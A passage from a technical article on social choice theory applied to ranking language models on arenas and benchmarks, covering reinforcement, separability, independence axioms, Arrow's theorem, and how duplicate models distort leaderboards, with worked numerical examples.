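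3. Merge the two groups. Reinforcement requires a to win alone. But b beats a by $2m - m = m$ votes. It also beats every other model, because the $2n + m$ newcomers all prefer b to it and outnumber the original $2n$.

Their argument therefore applies to every cycle without a tie, and the rule need not be neutral. Until recently, nobody knew the smallest number of judges that could produce the conflict. Young and Levenglick's original construction used 13, and Hervé Moulin asked for the minimum in a lecture in 2022. Brandt, Dong and Peters answered him in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (2024), using SAT solvers, which are programs that check whether a list of logical constraints can all hold at once. With three candidates, every Condorcet-consistent rule violates reinforcement once there are eight judges, but Minimax with suitable tie-breaking satisfies it when there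 are seven or fewer.

Which axiom should be given up depends on what group 1's ballots contribute. Supporters of reinforcement can argue that these ballots favour none of the three models, since any case for c based on them works equally well for a and for b. Adding them to group 2 should then not change the result. Supporters of Condorcet's principle can reply that group 1 prefers c to a by 4 to 2, a larger majority than group 2's 2 to 1 for a over c, so five of the nine judges in the combined data prefer c to a.

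In practice, the conflict arises only when one of the groups has a cycle or a tie at the top. If a is the Condorcet winner in both groups, it is also the Condorcet winner in the merged group, because its vote leads over each rival add up. This holds even when the groups compare pairs in different proportions, since a pair's merged win rate lies between its rates in the two groups. Bakshi and colleagues found that allowing for cycles barely improves predictions on Arena, which suggests that the conflict would seldom affect a leaderboard with many votes on each pair.

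### Why Kemeny's rule can satisfy both

Kemeny's rule avoids the conflict if its output is a set of rankings, because it satisfies reinforcement for rankings. It chooses the rankings that contradict the fewest judgments. The number of judgments a ranking contradicts in a merged dataset is the sum of the numbers it contradicts in the two parts, so a ranking that is best in both parts is also best in the whole. If such a ranking exists, any ranking that is not best in one of the parts contradicts more judgments in total and is not chosen.

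Kemeny's rule also never places a directly above b when a majority prefers b to a, because swapping them would reduce the number of contradicted judgments about that pair without affecting any others. A Condorcet winner must therefore come first, since no model can be directly above it. Young and Levenglick prove that Kemeny's rule is the only neutral rule returning sets of rankings that satisfies reinforcement, this majority condition, and its counterpart for ties. Under the tie condition, swapping two exactly tied neighbours in a best ranking gives another best ranking.

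The nine judges show why there is no contradiction. This table gives the number of judgments that each ranking contradicts:

| Ranking | Group 1 | Group 2 | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| a, c, b | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| b, a, c | 10 | 7 | 17 |
| b, c, a | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| c, a, b | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| c, b, a | 10 | 5 | 15 |

Group 1 has three best rankings: a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Group 2's only best ranking is a, c, b. The groups share a possible winner, a, but no ranking, so Kemeny's rule can return c, a, b for the merged group without violating reinforcement for rankings. If only its winners counted, Kemeny's rule would violate reinforcement, as every other Condorcet-consistent rule does.

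Kemeny's rule also violates separability. For two copies of group 1 plus one judge who ranks the models a, b, c, it returns a, b, c. For two copies of group 2, it returns a, c, b. Both rankings put a above c. But when all 19 judges are combined, majorities of 10 to 9 prefer c to a and c to b, and the rule returns c, a, b.

Kemeny's rule therefore gives an evaluator less than the theorem seems to promise. The guarantee applies only when the parts agree on a complete ranking, and on a leaderboard with 427 models two categories will almost never do so. They may well agree on which of two leading models is better, and about that the theorem says nothing. (Some rules that return a lottery satisfy both Condorcet consistency and reinforcement, in versions suited to lotteries.)

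### When Bradley–Terry breaks separability

Noothigattu and colleagues proved in 2020 that maximum likelihood violates separability for the same broad class of win curves that violates pairwise majority consistency. Their example uses two datasets, each with one pair missing:

| | a against c | c against b | b against a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | 6–4 | 100–1 | none |
| Dataset 2 | 6–4 | none | 100–1 |
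| Merged | 12–8 | 100–1 | 100–1 |

In dataset 1, model a is compared only with c, so the Bradley–Terry fit can match that result exactly, whatever the result between b and c. It puts a about 0.41 above c. In dataset 2, c is compared only with a, and the fit again puts a 0.41 above c. In the merged data, the three results form a cycle that no strengths can match. The fitted strengths become 0 for a, about 1.95 for b and about 3.90 for c, so c moves from just below a to far above it.

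The reversal comes from the missing pairs. Each dataset alone has only ten votes that bear on how a compares with c. The combined data also link c to a through b, with 202 votes and two very lopsided results. Noothigattu and colleagues consider the fit's behaviour "perfectly sensible", which seems right, since keeping a above c would mean ignoring almost all the new evidence.

If every pair within a dataset has the same number of votes, this can't happen. As shown at the start, the Bradley–Terry ranking is then the ranking by total wins. Suppose dataset 1 has $N_1$ votes on every pair and dataset 2 has $N_2$. The merged dataset has $N_1 + N_2$ votes on every pair, so its ranking also follows total wins, and

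$$W_i = W_i^{(1)} + W_i^{(2)}$$

If model a has more wins than model b in each of two datasets, it also has more wins in the combined dataset. The two datasets can differ greatly in size, as long as each one is balanced.

Bradley–Terry ranks models by total wins on balanced data because it uses the logistic curve. The Thurstone–Mosteller model uses the normal curve and doesn't rank by total wins, even on balanced data. In Noothigattu and colleagues' simulation with three models and equal counts, Thurstone–Mosteller violated separability in about 1.5% of pairs of datasets. The rate for Bradley–Terry under the same conditions is zero. Thurstone–Mosteller's rate rises with more models.

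It might seem enough for the two datasets to have the same mix of pairs, even an unbalanced one. For Bradley–Terry it isn't. Suppose a has met only c, c has also met d, and d has also met b, with 100 votes on each of these three pairs in each dataset:

| | a against c | c against d | d against b | Bradley–Terry lead of a over b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | 99–1 | 20–80 | 20–80 | 1.82 |
| Dataset 2 | 20–80 | 99–1 | 20–80 | 1.82 |
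| Merged | 119–81 | 119–81 | 40–160 | −0.62 |

Model a leads b in both datasets but trails b when they are combined. The fit converts a 99% win rate into a lead of 4.6 and the merged win rate of 59.5% into a lead of 0.4. Averaging the win rates and then converting the average into a lead gives a different answer from converting each win rate and then averaging the leads.

Csató shows that *least squares*, which chooses the scores whose differences come closest to the observed margins, avoids this. When the mix of pairs is the same in both datasets, its scores are a linear function of the results, so combining the datasets preserves the order of any two models on which both agree. In the chain above, a's total margin over b is 0.98 − 0.60 − 0.60 = −0.22 in each dataset and in the union, so least squares puts b ahead every time. Least squares isn't necessarily the better method here, because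 if the Bradley–Terry model is right, a 99% win rate shows a much larger gap in strength than a margin of 0.98 suggests. When the mix of pairs differs between datasets, least squares also violates separability, and even order preservation, a weaker axiom related to missing comparisons.

### Category and overall leaderboards

Arena's reweighting gives rare pairs more influence, but it doesn't change the order in Noothigattu and colleagues' example, so separability still fails. Reweighting can't supply the pairs missing from each dataset, and the pairs present form a chain that the fit matches exactly under any weights. When the datasets are merged with equal weight on all three pairs, c still has an average win rate of 70% and a only 30%.

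Reversals remain possible even when no pair is missing. The votes in the running example could come from two categories:

| | Coding | Writing | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | 33–22 | 33–22 | 66–44 |
| a against c | 18–2 | 48–42 | 66–44 |
| b against c | 95–5 | 5–5 | 100–10 |
| Borda score of a | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Borda score of b | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

Model a has a higher Borda score than b on coding and on writing, but b has the higher score overall. Bradley–Terry with equal weight per pair agrees with Borda in all three columns. The overall data have 110 votes on every pair, so weighting pairs equally changes nothing there.

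Model c is poor at coding and decent at writing. Judges mostly compared c with b on coding prompts, where c is easy to beat, and with a on writing prompts, where c is hard to beat. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds in every subgroup reverses in the total because the subgroups have different weights.

The general condition follows from the Borda formula. Let $w_{ij}^g$ be the share of votes that $i$ wins against $j$ in category $g$, and let $\lambda_{ij}^g$ be the share of that pair's votes that come from the category. With $k$ models, the overall score is

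$$B_i = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\sum_g \lambda_{ij}^g\, w_{ij}^g$$

If the share $\lambda_{ij}^g$ is the same for every pair, the overall score is a weighted average of the category scores, with the same weights for every model. A model that leads another in each category must then lead it overall. Weighting by pair gives every pair the same total weight but does not change these shares.

An evaluator who wants the guarantee can weight each vote by the frequency of its pair and category together, or average the category scores with fixed weights. With equal weights, a's average is 0.66 and b's is 0.56. Both methods add noise. In the example, the ten writing votes between b and c would count as much as the 95–5 result on coding, although their win rate has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. With Arena's average of about 100 votes per pair, ten categories of equal size would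 leave an average of about ten votes per cell, and many cells would be empty.

Random assignment is an easier protection. If a site draws the two models without regard to the prompt, each pair should get the same mix of categories, apart from chance. The reversal above requires very different mixes. If half of the votes between a and c were on coding, about 93% of the votes between b and c would have to be on coding. But sites add and remove models, and the prompts that people type change over the years, so a new model and an old one can get different mixes even when each draw is random.

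Small differences can matter at the top of a leaderboard. Suppose that coding's share of votes is ten percentage points higher for b than for a, and that b's win rate is five percentage points higher on coding than elsewhere. This difference in mix alone raises b's overall win rate by half a percentage point, or about 3.5 Elo points against closely matched opponents. The top two text models on Arena in November 2026 were four Elo points apart.

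Combining monthly leaderboards is more likely to reverse a ranking than combining categories, because the available opponents change from month to month. Some pairs have votes in one month and none in the next, as in Noothigattu and colleagues' example. A model could lead a rival every month and still trail it in the combined fit because the two faced different newcomers. Fitting all the months together is usually still better, since it uses the comparisons that link those newcomers to estimate how strong they were.

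The guarantee also requires that every vote belong to exactly one category. If a prompt can count as both coding and mathematics, or if some prompts fit no published category, a model may lead in every published category and still trail overall, even if the ranking method satisfies separability.

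## Independence from other models and missing comparisons

Merging two months of votes can reverse the order of two models, a and b, because they faced different new models. Their order then depends partly on how good those new models are, which the makers of a and b may consider irrelevant. Two axioms restrict which votes may determine the order of a and b.

### Two independence axioms

*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA) requires a ranking rule to order models a and b using only the votes between them. If two datasets contain the same votes between a and b, the rule must put a and b in the same order in both.

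Bradley–Terry violates this in the running example, where whether b ranks above a depends on b's lead over c. If b leads c by 60 votes to 50 instead of 100 to 10, b's strength falls from 0.16 to −0.34. Then a, still at 0, ranks first, although no vote between a and b has changed. The Borda order also reverses, because b's score falls from 0.65 to 0.47 while a's stays at 0.60.

*Independence of irrelevant matches* is weaker. It requires only that votes involving neither a nor b leave their order unchanged, so b's record against c may still count. The axiom applies only when there are at least four models. Borda and Copeland satisfy it because they compute each model's score from that model's own comparisons. Kemeny's rule violates it. Suppose a beats c and d beats b by landslides, b narrowly beats a, a ties with d, and b ties with c. If c beats d by a landslide, Kemeny's rule returns a, c,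 d, b. If d beats c by a landslide, it returns d, b, a, c. Bradley–Terry also violates the axiom, as in the earlier random dataset where votes between b and c reversed the order of a and d.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that IIA conflicts with conditions that few people would want to drop. Suppose at least two voters each rank at least three alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* lists the conditions that no rule can satisfy together with IIA:

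- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule gives a result for every combination of rankings.
- *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking, possibly with ties, so it contains no cycles.
- *Weak Pareto*: unanimous preferences prevail, as in the election version of Pareto efficiency.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no voter whose strict preferences always prevail.

The theorem is about rankings, but it also applies to rules that use comparison counts. Anyone can turn a set of rankings into counts, so a rule for counts that met all these conditions would give a rule for rankings that met them too. That rule couldn't have a dictator, because counts don't record who cast which vote.

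For rules that treat all judges and all models alike, the proof is short. Suppose three judges vote on every pair. By IIA and neutrality, a 2–1 vote must have the same effect on every pair: the winner ranks higher, the loser ranks higher, or the two tie. Ana, Bob and Carla's preferences for colours formed a cycle of 2–1 votes. Ranking every winner higher would reproduce that cycle and ranking every loser higher would reverse it, but a ranking cannot contain a cycle, so a 2–1 vote must always produce a tie. Now suppose two judges rank the models a, b, c and the third ranks them c, a, b. Both a and b beat c by 2–1, so both tie with c and therefore with each other. This violates Pareto, because all three judges prefer a to b.

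IIA fails in an even simpler way on an arena. Suppose judges prefer a to b by 66 votes to 44, and nobody has compared c with either model. If there were no votes at all, neutrality would make all three models tie. IIA then requires a and c to tie whenever no votes compare them, and the same holds for b and c. So a and b must also tie, despite the 110 votes between them. A rule that gives a complete ranking when some pairs of models haven't been compared must either ignore votes like these or violate IIA.

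Publishing scores instead of ranks doesn't prevent a new model from reversing the order of two others, since the scores imply a ranking. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, distinguish *cardinal* benchmarks, which combine numerical scores, from *ordinal* ones, which combine rankings. A cardinal benchmark can avoid the problem. For example, a model's average accuracy on a fixed set of questions depends only on its own answers, so adding a model doesn't affect how two others compare. Pairwise judgments record only which of two answers is better, so they don't provide such a score.

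### Ranking by wins in a complete tournament

Independence of irrelevant matches is much easier to satisfy than IIA when every pair has met. In 1980 the economist Ariel Rubinstein studied tournaments in which each pair plays once and nobody draws. He proved that ranking players by their number of wins is the only method that satisfies neutrality, independence of irrelevant matches and a form of positive responsiveness. This form of positive responsiveness requires that if a ranks at least as high as b, and one of a's losses becomes a win, then a ranks strictly above b.

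With three players, neutrality and positive responsiveness are enough to determine the ranking. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, neutrality makes all three tie. If a beats c instead, a has gained a win, so positive responsiveness ranks it above both others. Player b must also rank above c. If c tied with b or ranked above it, giving c back its win over a would put c strictly above b, but that change restores the three-way tie. Larger tournaments also need the independence axiom.

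A year later Shmuel Nitzan and Rubinstein characterised the Borda ranking in a similar way, for many judges whose pairwise preferences may form cycles. The two theorems give different orders in the running example because they count different things as a match. If a match is the majority result on a pair, a wins two matches and comes first, as under Copeland's rule. If every vote is a match, b has 144 wins to a's 132. Independence of irrelevant matches doesn't favour either definition of a match, so it doesn't settle the earlier dispute between majorities and margins.

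Agreement between methods on complete data can be weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. *DashArena* (2026) had an AI judge compare eight models at building data dashboards, and found the same order with Bradley–Terry, Thurstone–Mosteller and average win rates. It concludes that the order is robust to the choice of method. The judge gave 3,325 preferences on 120 tasks, close to the 3,360 expected from judging each of the 28 pairs once per task. If that was the design, the data were almost balanced, and Bradley–Terry and average win rates were very likely to give the same order. The agreement with Thurstone–Mosteller is better evidence that the order is robust.

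### Self-consistency

In most arenas, models have faced different opponents. *Age of LLM* (2026), a tournament in which language models play a strategy game, ranks models by points per match but notes that this figure isn't comparable between models with different opponents. It therefore also fits a Bradley–Terry model, although the confidence intervals of the top three models overlap.

In 1997, Chebotarev and Shamis formulated an axiom for such data called *self-consistency*. Suppose one can pair each of model a's comparisons with one of model b's so that, in every pair, a's result is at least as good and a's opponent ranks at least as high. Then a must rank at least as high as b. If, in any pair, a's result is strictly better or its opponent ranks strictly higher, a must rank strictly higher than b. The axiom gets its name because the opponents' ranks come from the rule's own output. It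 restricts only the order of models with the same number of comparisons.

Bradley–Terry satisfies self-consistency when the fit is finite and all votes have equal weight. At the best fit, each model's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Suppose a's record is better than b's in the sense just described, but the fit makes a no stronger than b. If a has better results, it has more actual wins than b but no more predicted wins, since it is no stronger and its opponents are no weaker. If a's only advantage is stronger opponents, it has at least as many actual wins as b but fewer predicted wins. Either way, predicted and actual wins can't match for both models.

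Average win rates violate the axiom, because they give a 50% result the same value against any opponent.

Self-consistency alone doesn't guarantee a sensible ranking. *An impossibility theorem for paired comparisons* (Csató, 2018) gives an example with six players in a ring, each playing their two neighbours. Player 1 beats player 6, player 3 beats player 4, and all other matches are draws. One self-consistent ranking puts players 1, 2 and 3 in a tie for first. Another puts player 5 first, then 4 and 6, then 1 and 3, and player 2 last, so both winners rank below the players they beat. This second ranking satisfies the axiom because the winners' other opponent, player 2, is at the bottom, so their records can't be compared with the losers' under the axiom.

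### Csató's impossibility theorem

Csató proves that no rule satisfies both self-consistency and independence of irrelevant matches once there are four models. In his counterexample, the four form a ring: a meets b, b meets c, c meets d, and d meets a. Let each pair have 100 votes. Three pairs split 50–50, and d beats c by 80 to 20. Self-consistency then determines the order of a and b:

1. Models a and c have both met b and d. Both tied with b, but a tied with d while c lost to it. So a ranks above c.
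2. Models b and d have both met a and c. Both tied with a, but d beat c while b only tied with it. So d ranks above b.
3. Suppose b ranks level with a or higher. Then d ranks above c, by steps 1 and 2. Both a and b only have ties, a's against b and d, and b's against a and c. Since b ranks no lower than a, and d ranks above c, a has the stronger opponents and must rank above b. This is a contradiction, so a ranks above b.

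Now let c beat d by 80 to 20 instead. By the same argument, with a and b swapped and c and d swapped, b ranks above a. Only the votes between c and d have changed, but under independence of irrelevant matches, those votes must not affect the order of a and b.

Bradley–Terry follows self-consistency here. It puts model a about 55 Elo points above model b in the first case and 55 points below it in the second. Average win rates follow independence and leave both models at 50%.

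The conflict disappears in a *round-robin*, where every pair of models has the same number of votes. Ranking by total wins always satisfies independence of irrelevant matches, and it could violate self-consistency only if model a did at least as well as model b against stronger opponents without getting more wins. In a round-robin, a and b have the same opponents except each other, so a's opponents can be stronger only if b has more wins than a, in which case a hasn't done as well as b.

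### Order preservation

Under two mild conditions, full separability implies independence of irrelevant matches (see the previous section), so it also conflicts with self-consistency. *Some impossibilities of ranking in generalized tournaments* (Csató, 2018) shows that even a much weaker version of full separability conflicts with self-consistency.

*Order preservation* applies only when every model has the same number of comparisons within each of two datasets. If model a ranks at least as high as model b in both datasets, it must also do so in their union, and it must rank strictly higher in the union if it ranks strictly higher in either dataset. Csató proves, without assuming neutrality, that no rule satisfies both order preservation and self-consistency.

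The counterexample again has four models. In dataset 1, they form the same ring and every match is a tie, so self-consistency ranks all four equally. In dataset 2, a and b both lose to c and tie with d, so a and b are level and c ranks above d. Order preservation therefore requires a and b to be level in the union, with c above d. But in the union, a has ties with b, d and d and a loss to c, while b has ties with a, c and d and a loss to c. Apart from their tie with each other, their results differ only in that b has a tie with c where a has a second tie with d. Since c is stronger than d, self-consistency ranks b above a.

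The same paper has a more direct warning for sites that score each period separately and then combine the scores. Suppose a beats d in the first month, while b and c don't play. In the second month, a ties with b, and c ties with d. Within each month, a rule that treats matches and models alike must give b and c equal scores, so any combination of those scores is also equal for both. But b tied with the first month's winner and c tied with its loser, and only a calculation that uses both months together can give b credit for that.

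### What an arena should give up

An arena with incomplete data should give up independence of irrelevant matches and order preservation before it gives up crediting models for strong opponents. In the ring example, a tied with d and b tied with c. Those results are equally good only if c and d are equally good, and the votes between c and d are the most direct evidence of whether they are. Any correction for the strength of opponents has to use such votes. Csató also finds self-consistency harder to dispute than independence.

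As noted under monotonicity, votes between two rivals can lower a model's rank, and some of those votes may be careless or dishonest. But ignoring all votes between rivals would reward a model for facing weak opponents, which seems worse when the site chooses the matchups.

The site can also limit the problem by how it chooses pairs. If a has met every other model as often as b has, the argument that made Bradley–Terry match Borda on balanced data applies to just that pair. The one with more wins ranks higher, and votes between other models can't reverse their order. Csató proves a more general version for least squares, which he calls *macrovertex autonomy*. If all members of a group have met each outsider equally often, votes between outsiders can't change the order within the group. So a site could protect the order of its top ten from such votes by giving those ten the same schedule against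 everyone else, without balancing all 90,951 pairs.

Arena's reweighting sacrifices some self-consistency. Suppose a and b never meet, x beats y by 70 to 30, and the other results are:

| | Against x | Against y | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model a | 50 of 100 | 5 of 10 | 55 of 110 |
| Model b | 7 of 10 | 48 of 100 | 55 of 110 |

Both models won half their votes, but a mostly faced the stronger opponent, so self-consistency and the unweighted fit rank a first. If each pair gets equal weight, b's seven wins in ten against x count as much as a's 50 in 100, and b ranks first. With so few votes, this is a poor reason to prefer b. If every vote count were a hundred times larger, b really would have the better average record against x and y, and the weighted order would be easier to defend.

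### Ways round Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem requires a rule to handle every combination of rankings. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ask whether real benchmarks are orderly enough that a rule doesn't need to. They treat metrics, such as accuracy and speed, as voters that rank the models on each subject of a benchmark. They look for three patterns under which pairwise majority gives a proper ranking and satisfies IIA, Pareto and non-dictatorship. The first two patterns require an odd number of voters.

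- Preferences are *single-peaked* if the models fit on a line so that each voter has a favourite and likes models less the further they lie from it in either direction.
- They are *group-separable* if every set of models splits into two groups such that each voter ranks one group entirely above the other. Voters may disagree about which group is better.
- They are *distance-restricted to degree 1* if any two voters disagree about at most one pair of models.

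Single-peakedness rules out cycles. If three models lie in the order x, m, y along the line, nobody ranks m last. Anyone who prefers x to m must therefore rank the models x, m, y, so if a majority prefers x to m, that is also the majority order. The same holds with x and y exchanged. If neither x nor y beats m, then m beats both, and there is no cycle.

Gordienko and colleagues tested the patterns on HELM's version of MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, using 83 sets of three to nine models and 42 sets of metrics. Preferences were single-peaked on all 57 subjects in 40.9% of the combinations. This rose to 99% when all the metrics measured accuracy, as expected, because those metrics differ only in how strictly they match an answer's format. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, 39.8% of individual cases were single-peaked, but pairwise majority gave a ranking without cycles in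 80.8%.

The patterns are also likely to occur by chance in small sets. With three models and three metrics, 92.6% of cases were single-peaked, but so are 77.8% of random ones. The evidence is stronger for nine models, where 22.6% of cases were single-peaked, compared with less than 0.01% of random ones. On OpenML, a collection of 80 datasets with seven classifiers each, no dataset was single-peaked and only four were group-separable. Majorities still gave a complete ranking on 40 of the 80 datasets, and one classifier beat all the others on 61.

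This solution is of little use to arenas in its strict form, because a few judges with unusual preferences among thousands are enough to break single-peakedness, and two models that have never been compared have no majority between them. But majorities can form a ranking without these patterns, and the weakness of cycles in Arena's data, described earlier, suggests that majorities between well-sampled models may do so. Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking this directly. If there is a cycle, they look for a model that beats every other model. If there is none, they report the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it.

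### How much the list of models matters

Gordienko and colleagues also measured how often adding a new model reverses the order of two existing ones. For each MMLU subject, they took the 15 most accurate models, ranked them by their average rank on accuracy, speed and output length, and then added one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, at least two of the original models changed order. In world history, adding Llama 2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, below Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15 models, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered Claude's rank on speed but not GPT-3.5's.

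The count of 44 subjects overstates the risk for an arena. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, and a subject counts if even one pair reverses. With only three voters, average ranks are also often very close.

Zhang and Hardt similarly found that rankings in seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks were highly unstable under irrelevant changes. The page for their software, Social Foundations of Computation's *BenchBench* (2024), gives adding weak models as an example. The more the evaluation of the models differed between a benchmark's tasks, the more sensitive its ranking was. This makes sense for ordinal benchmarks, because if the models are in the same order on every task, adding another can't reverse the order of any two when ranks are averaged.

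Letting a model's rank depend on other models can make a benchmark harder to rig. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* calculates how many tasks a developer would have to train on to bring a given model to first place. On BIG-Bench Hard, with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median was 22 tasks under average win rate, the only one of the three rules tested that violates IIA, compared with 13 under average score and 12 under pairwise majority.

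One new model has little influence on a large leaderboard. Suppose a site ranks 427 models by average win rate and adds another, and a's win rate against the new model is 20 percentage points higher than b's. This raises a's average relative to b's by 20/427, or about 0.05 percentage points, which is worth roughly a third of an Elo point between closely matched models. In the three-model example, c supplies half of b's score, and a single new model decides which model comes first. A large leaderboard's ranking is vulnerable mainly when many models with similar strengths and weaknesses enter together.

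## Independence from duplicate models

Models with similar strengths and weaknesses often enter a leaderboard together. A developer may submit several checkpoints from one training run, or a second version with slightly different fine-tuning, with almost no effort. If these near-copies change the order of other models, a developer can alter the ranking, even by accident, without improving any model.

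Elections have the same problem. In 1934 Peter Zimmerman narrowly lost the Republican primary for governor of Oregon to Joe Dunne, then ran as an independent. Zimmerman and Dunne together received 182,442 votes, but the Democrat, Charles Martin, won with 116,677. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues give this example in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025). They add that Nicolaus Tideman, who devised ranked pairs, once won a grade-school election after nominating his opponent's best friend.

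### Two axioms about clones

In 1987 Tideman defined a group of candidates as *clones* if no voter ranks anyone else between them. Voters may disagree about the order within the group and about how good the group is. *Independence of clones* requires that removing one clone changes neither whether some member of the group wins nor whether any particular outsider wins. For a clone set $K$, a member $x$ and an outsider $y$,

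$$K \cap F(D) \neq \varnothing \iff (K \setminus \{x\}) \cap F(D_{-x}) \neq \varnothing \qquad \text{and} \qquad y \in F(D) \iff y \in F(D_{-x})$$

where $D_{-x}$ is the same dataset without $x$.

This leaves open which clone should win. Berker and colleagues give an example with twelve voters, in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ are clones:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | $x_1$, $x_2$, y, z |
| 2 | $x_2$, $x_1$, y, z |
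| 4 | y, z, $x_2$, $x_1$ |
| 3 | z, $x_2$, $x_1$, y |

The *single transferable vote* repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places. Here it eliminates $x_2$, then $z$, then $y$, so $x_1$ wins. The rule satisfies independence of clones, and $x_1$ would also have won if $x_2$ had never run. But nine of the twelve voters prefer $x_2$ to $x_1$.

*Composition consistency*, which Laffond and coauthors introduced in 1996, is stronger. It requires the rule to give the same result as a two-stage procedure that first applies the rule to the clone sets, treating each as a single candidate, and then applies it within the winning set. Here, $x_2$ must win. The difference matters when choosing one of a developer's five versions of a model.

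Berker and colleagues prove that no anonymous rule that returns rankings satisfies composition consistency. Suppose one judge ranks three models x, y, z and another ranks them z, y, x. Every pair is tied, so a rule that treats all judges alike and all models alike must allow both orders of any two. Both {x, y} and {y, z} are clone sets. Treating x and y as a unit allows the rankings xyz, yxz, zxy and zyx. Treating y and z as a unit allows xyz, xzy, yzx and zyx. These lists differ, so the rule can't return both. The conflict comes from exact ties, and they note that an odd number of judges avoids it.

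### How copies change an average win rate

We now add copies of b to the running example and assume that each copy ties 55–55 with b and with every other copy. Like b, each copy loses to a by 44 to 66 and beats c by 100 to 10.

| Copies of b added | Wins for a | Wins for b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 132 | 144 |
| 1 | 198 | 199 |
| 2 | 264 | 254 |

When the developer of b releases two copies of it, a overtakes b and takes first place. The data are balanced, so Bradley–Terry gives the same ranking, with strengths of 0 for a, −0.08 for b and its copies, and −1.66 for c.

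Each copy of b is one more opponent against which a wins 60% of the time and b only 50%. A copy of any model improves a's standing relative to b's if a has the higher win rate against that model. A copy of a would therefore help a too, since a would win 50% of the time against the copy and b only 40%. A copy of c would help b.

Slightly worse copies have the opposite effect. If all 110 judges preferred b to each of its two copies and the other results stayed the same, b would have 364 wins to a's 264. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) proves that enough copies of b, each ranked just below it, can overturn any Borda lead of a over b, provided at least one voter prefers b to a. Each copy adds a point to b's score for every voter, but adds a point to a's score only for voters who prefer a to b.

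Real versions of a model fall somewhere between these cases. In the example, a copy helps b only if b beats it more than 60% of the time. Llama 3 70B's win rate against Llama 3 8B, mentioned earlier, is above that threshold. A model can therefore benefit from having a weaker version of itself on the leaderboard, even though an identical copy can hurt it.

Copies also distort Elo's predictions. In an example from Lanctot and colleagues, agent A beats agent B 55% of the time, B beats agent C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B, Elo still ranks the agents A, B, C, but it predicts that A will beat C only 63.1% of the time.

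Part of that error is present even without copies. With a single B and equal weight on each pair, a Bradley–Terry fit gives A a 78% chance of beating C. As copies of B are added, the prediction falls towards 57%, which is what A's and C's results against B alone imply. Enough copies of a model effectively make it the baseline for the whole leaderboard, with the drawbacks of a fixed baseline described earlier.

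### Varied preferences and a single strength

If the Bradley–Terry model were true and votes were unlimited, adding copies would not change the estimated strengths, because the original strengths would already match every win rate, including those of the copies. In the examples above, no set of strengths matches all the results, and each copy gives more weight to some of the mismatched results.

Varied preferences are enough to cause such a mismatch. If each judge follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own strengths for the alternatives, the pooled votes generally don't follow any single Bradley–Terry model. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) assume such judges in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*. They call a method robust if, for any tolerance, adding an alternative close enough to an existing one changes no score by more than that tolerance. Standard maximum likelihood with a penalty on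 large scores isn't robust, even when the data match the population's win rates exactly, because it ranks alternatives by average win rate. For learned reward models, they propose giving less weight to alternatives that closely resemble others.

Condorcet-consistent rules keep a in first place in the running example however many copies of b are added, since a beats every one of them. But when majorities form a cycle, copies can change the outcome under some of these rules. Suppose x beats y by 10 votes, y beats z by 30 and z beats x by 16. Kemeny's rule overrules the smallest victory and returns the ranking y, z, x. Now add a copy of y that ties with it. Overruling x's victories over both would mean overruling a total margin of 20 votes, while the margin of z's victory over x is still 16, so Kemeny's rule overrules z's victory instead and puts x first. Copeland's rule changes from a three-way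 tie to a win for x, because x now beats two models instead of one.

Ranked pairs and Schulze's method compare victories one at a time instead of adding them up. The 10-vote victories remain the smallest in the cycle however many there are, so y or its copy wins. Both methods satisfy independence of clones, although ranked pairs needs a suitable way of breaking ties. Berker and colleagues show that Schulze's method fails composition consistency. They also show that ranked pairs satisfies it if one fixed judge's ranking breaks all ties, but this tie-breaking rule violates anonymity. Maximal lotteries also satisfy composition consistency.

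The *River* method of Döring and colleagues works like ranked pairs but also skips any victory over a model that already has an accepted defeat. With suitable tie-breaking, its winner doesn't change when someone adds a model that every judge ranks below an existing one, even if other models lie between the two. A cheaper, weaker version of a flagship model could fit that description without being a clone. Ranked pairs and Schulze's method lack this further protection. It has little use in an arena, because thousands of judges will hardly ever be unanimous.

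### Extra copies as extra chances

Listing copies of a model can help a developer even if Bradley–Terry is exactly right. With a limited number of votes, each copy's score depends partly on chance, so the higher of two copies' scores is on average higher than the score of a single copy. This benefits a developer who cares mainly about its best-placed model. For example, two identical Cohere models scored 1052 and 1069.

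Hays and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. They assume that every pair has the same number of votes and that developers want to come first on certain leaderboards, such as those for all models, open-weight models or cheap models. A model is *competitive* if, on leaderboards that matter to its developer, the chance that it wins and the chance that none of the developer's models wins both reach some minimum. Once there are enough models and enough votes per pair, an extra copy of a competitive model always raises the developer's expected payoff.

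A copy is also a new opponent for every other model, which can shift the scores in either direction. Hays and colleagues show that this effect becomes small with many models and many votes, so the benefit of the extra draw outweighs it. In the theorem, the minimum chance of winning stays fixed as the number of votes grows. On a real leaderboard, more votes reduce luck, so a model that is slightly better than the rest wins almost every time and fewer models remain competitive.

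Entering copies of a model can greatly increase a developer's chance of first place. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance. If one of them enters five copies instead of one, its chance rises to 5/14, or about 36%.

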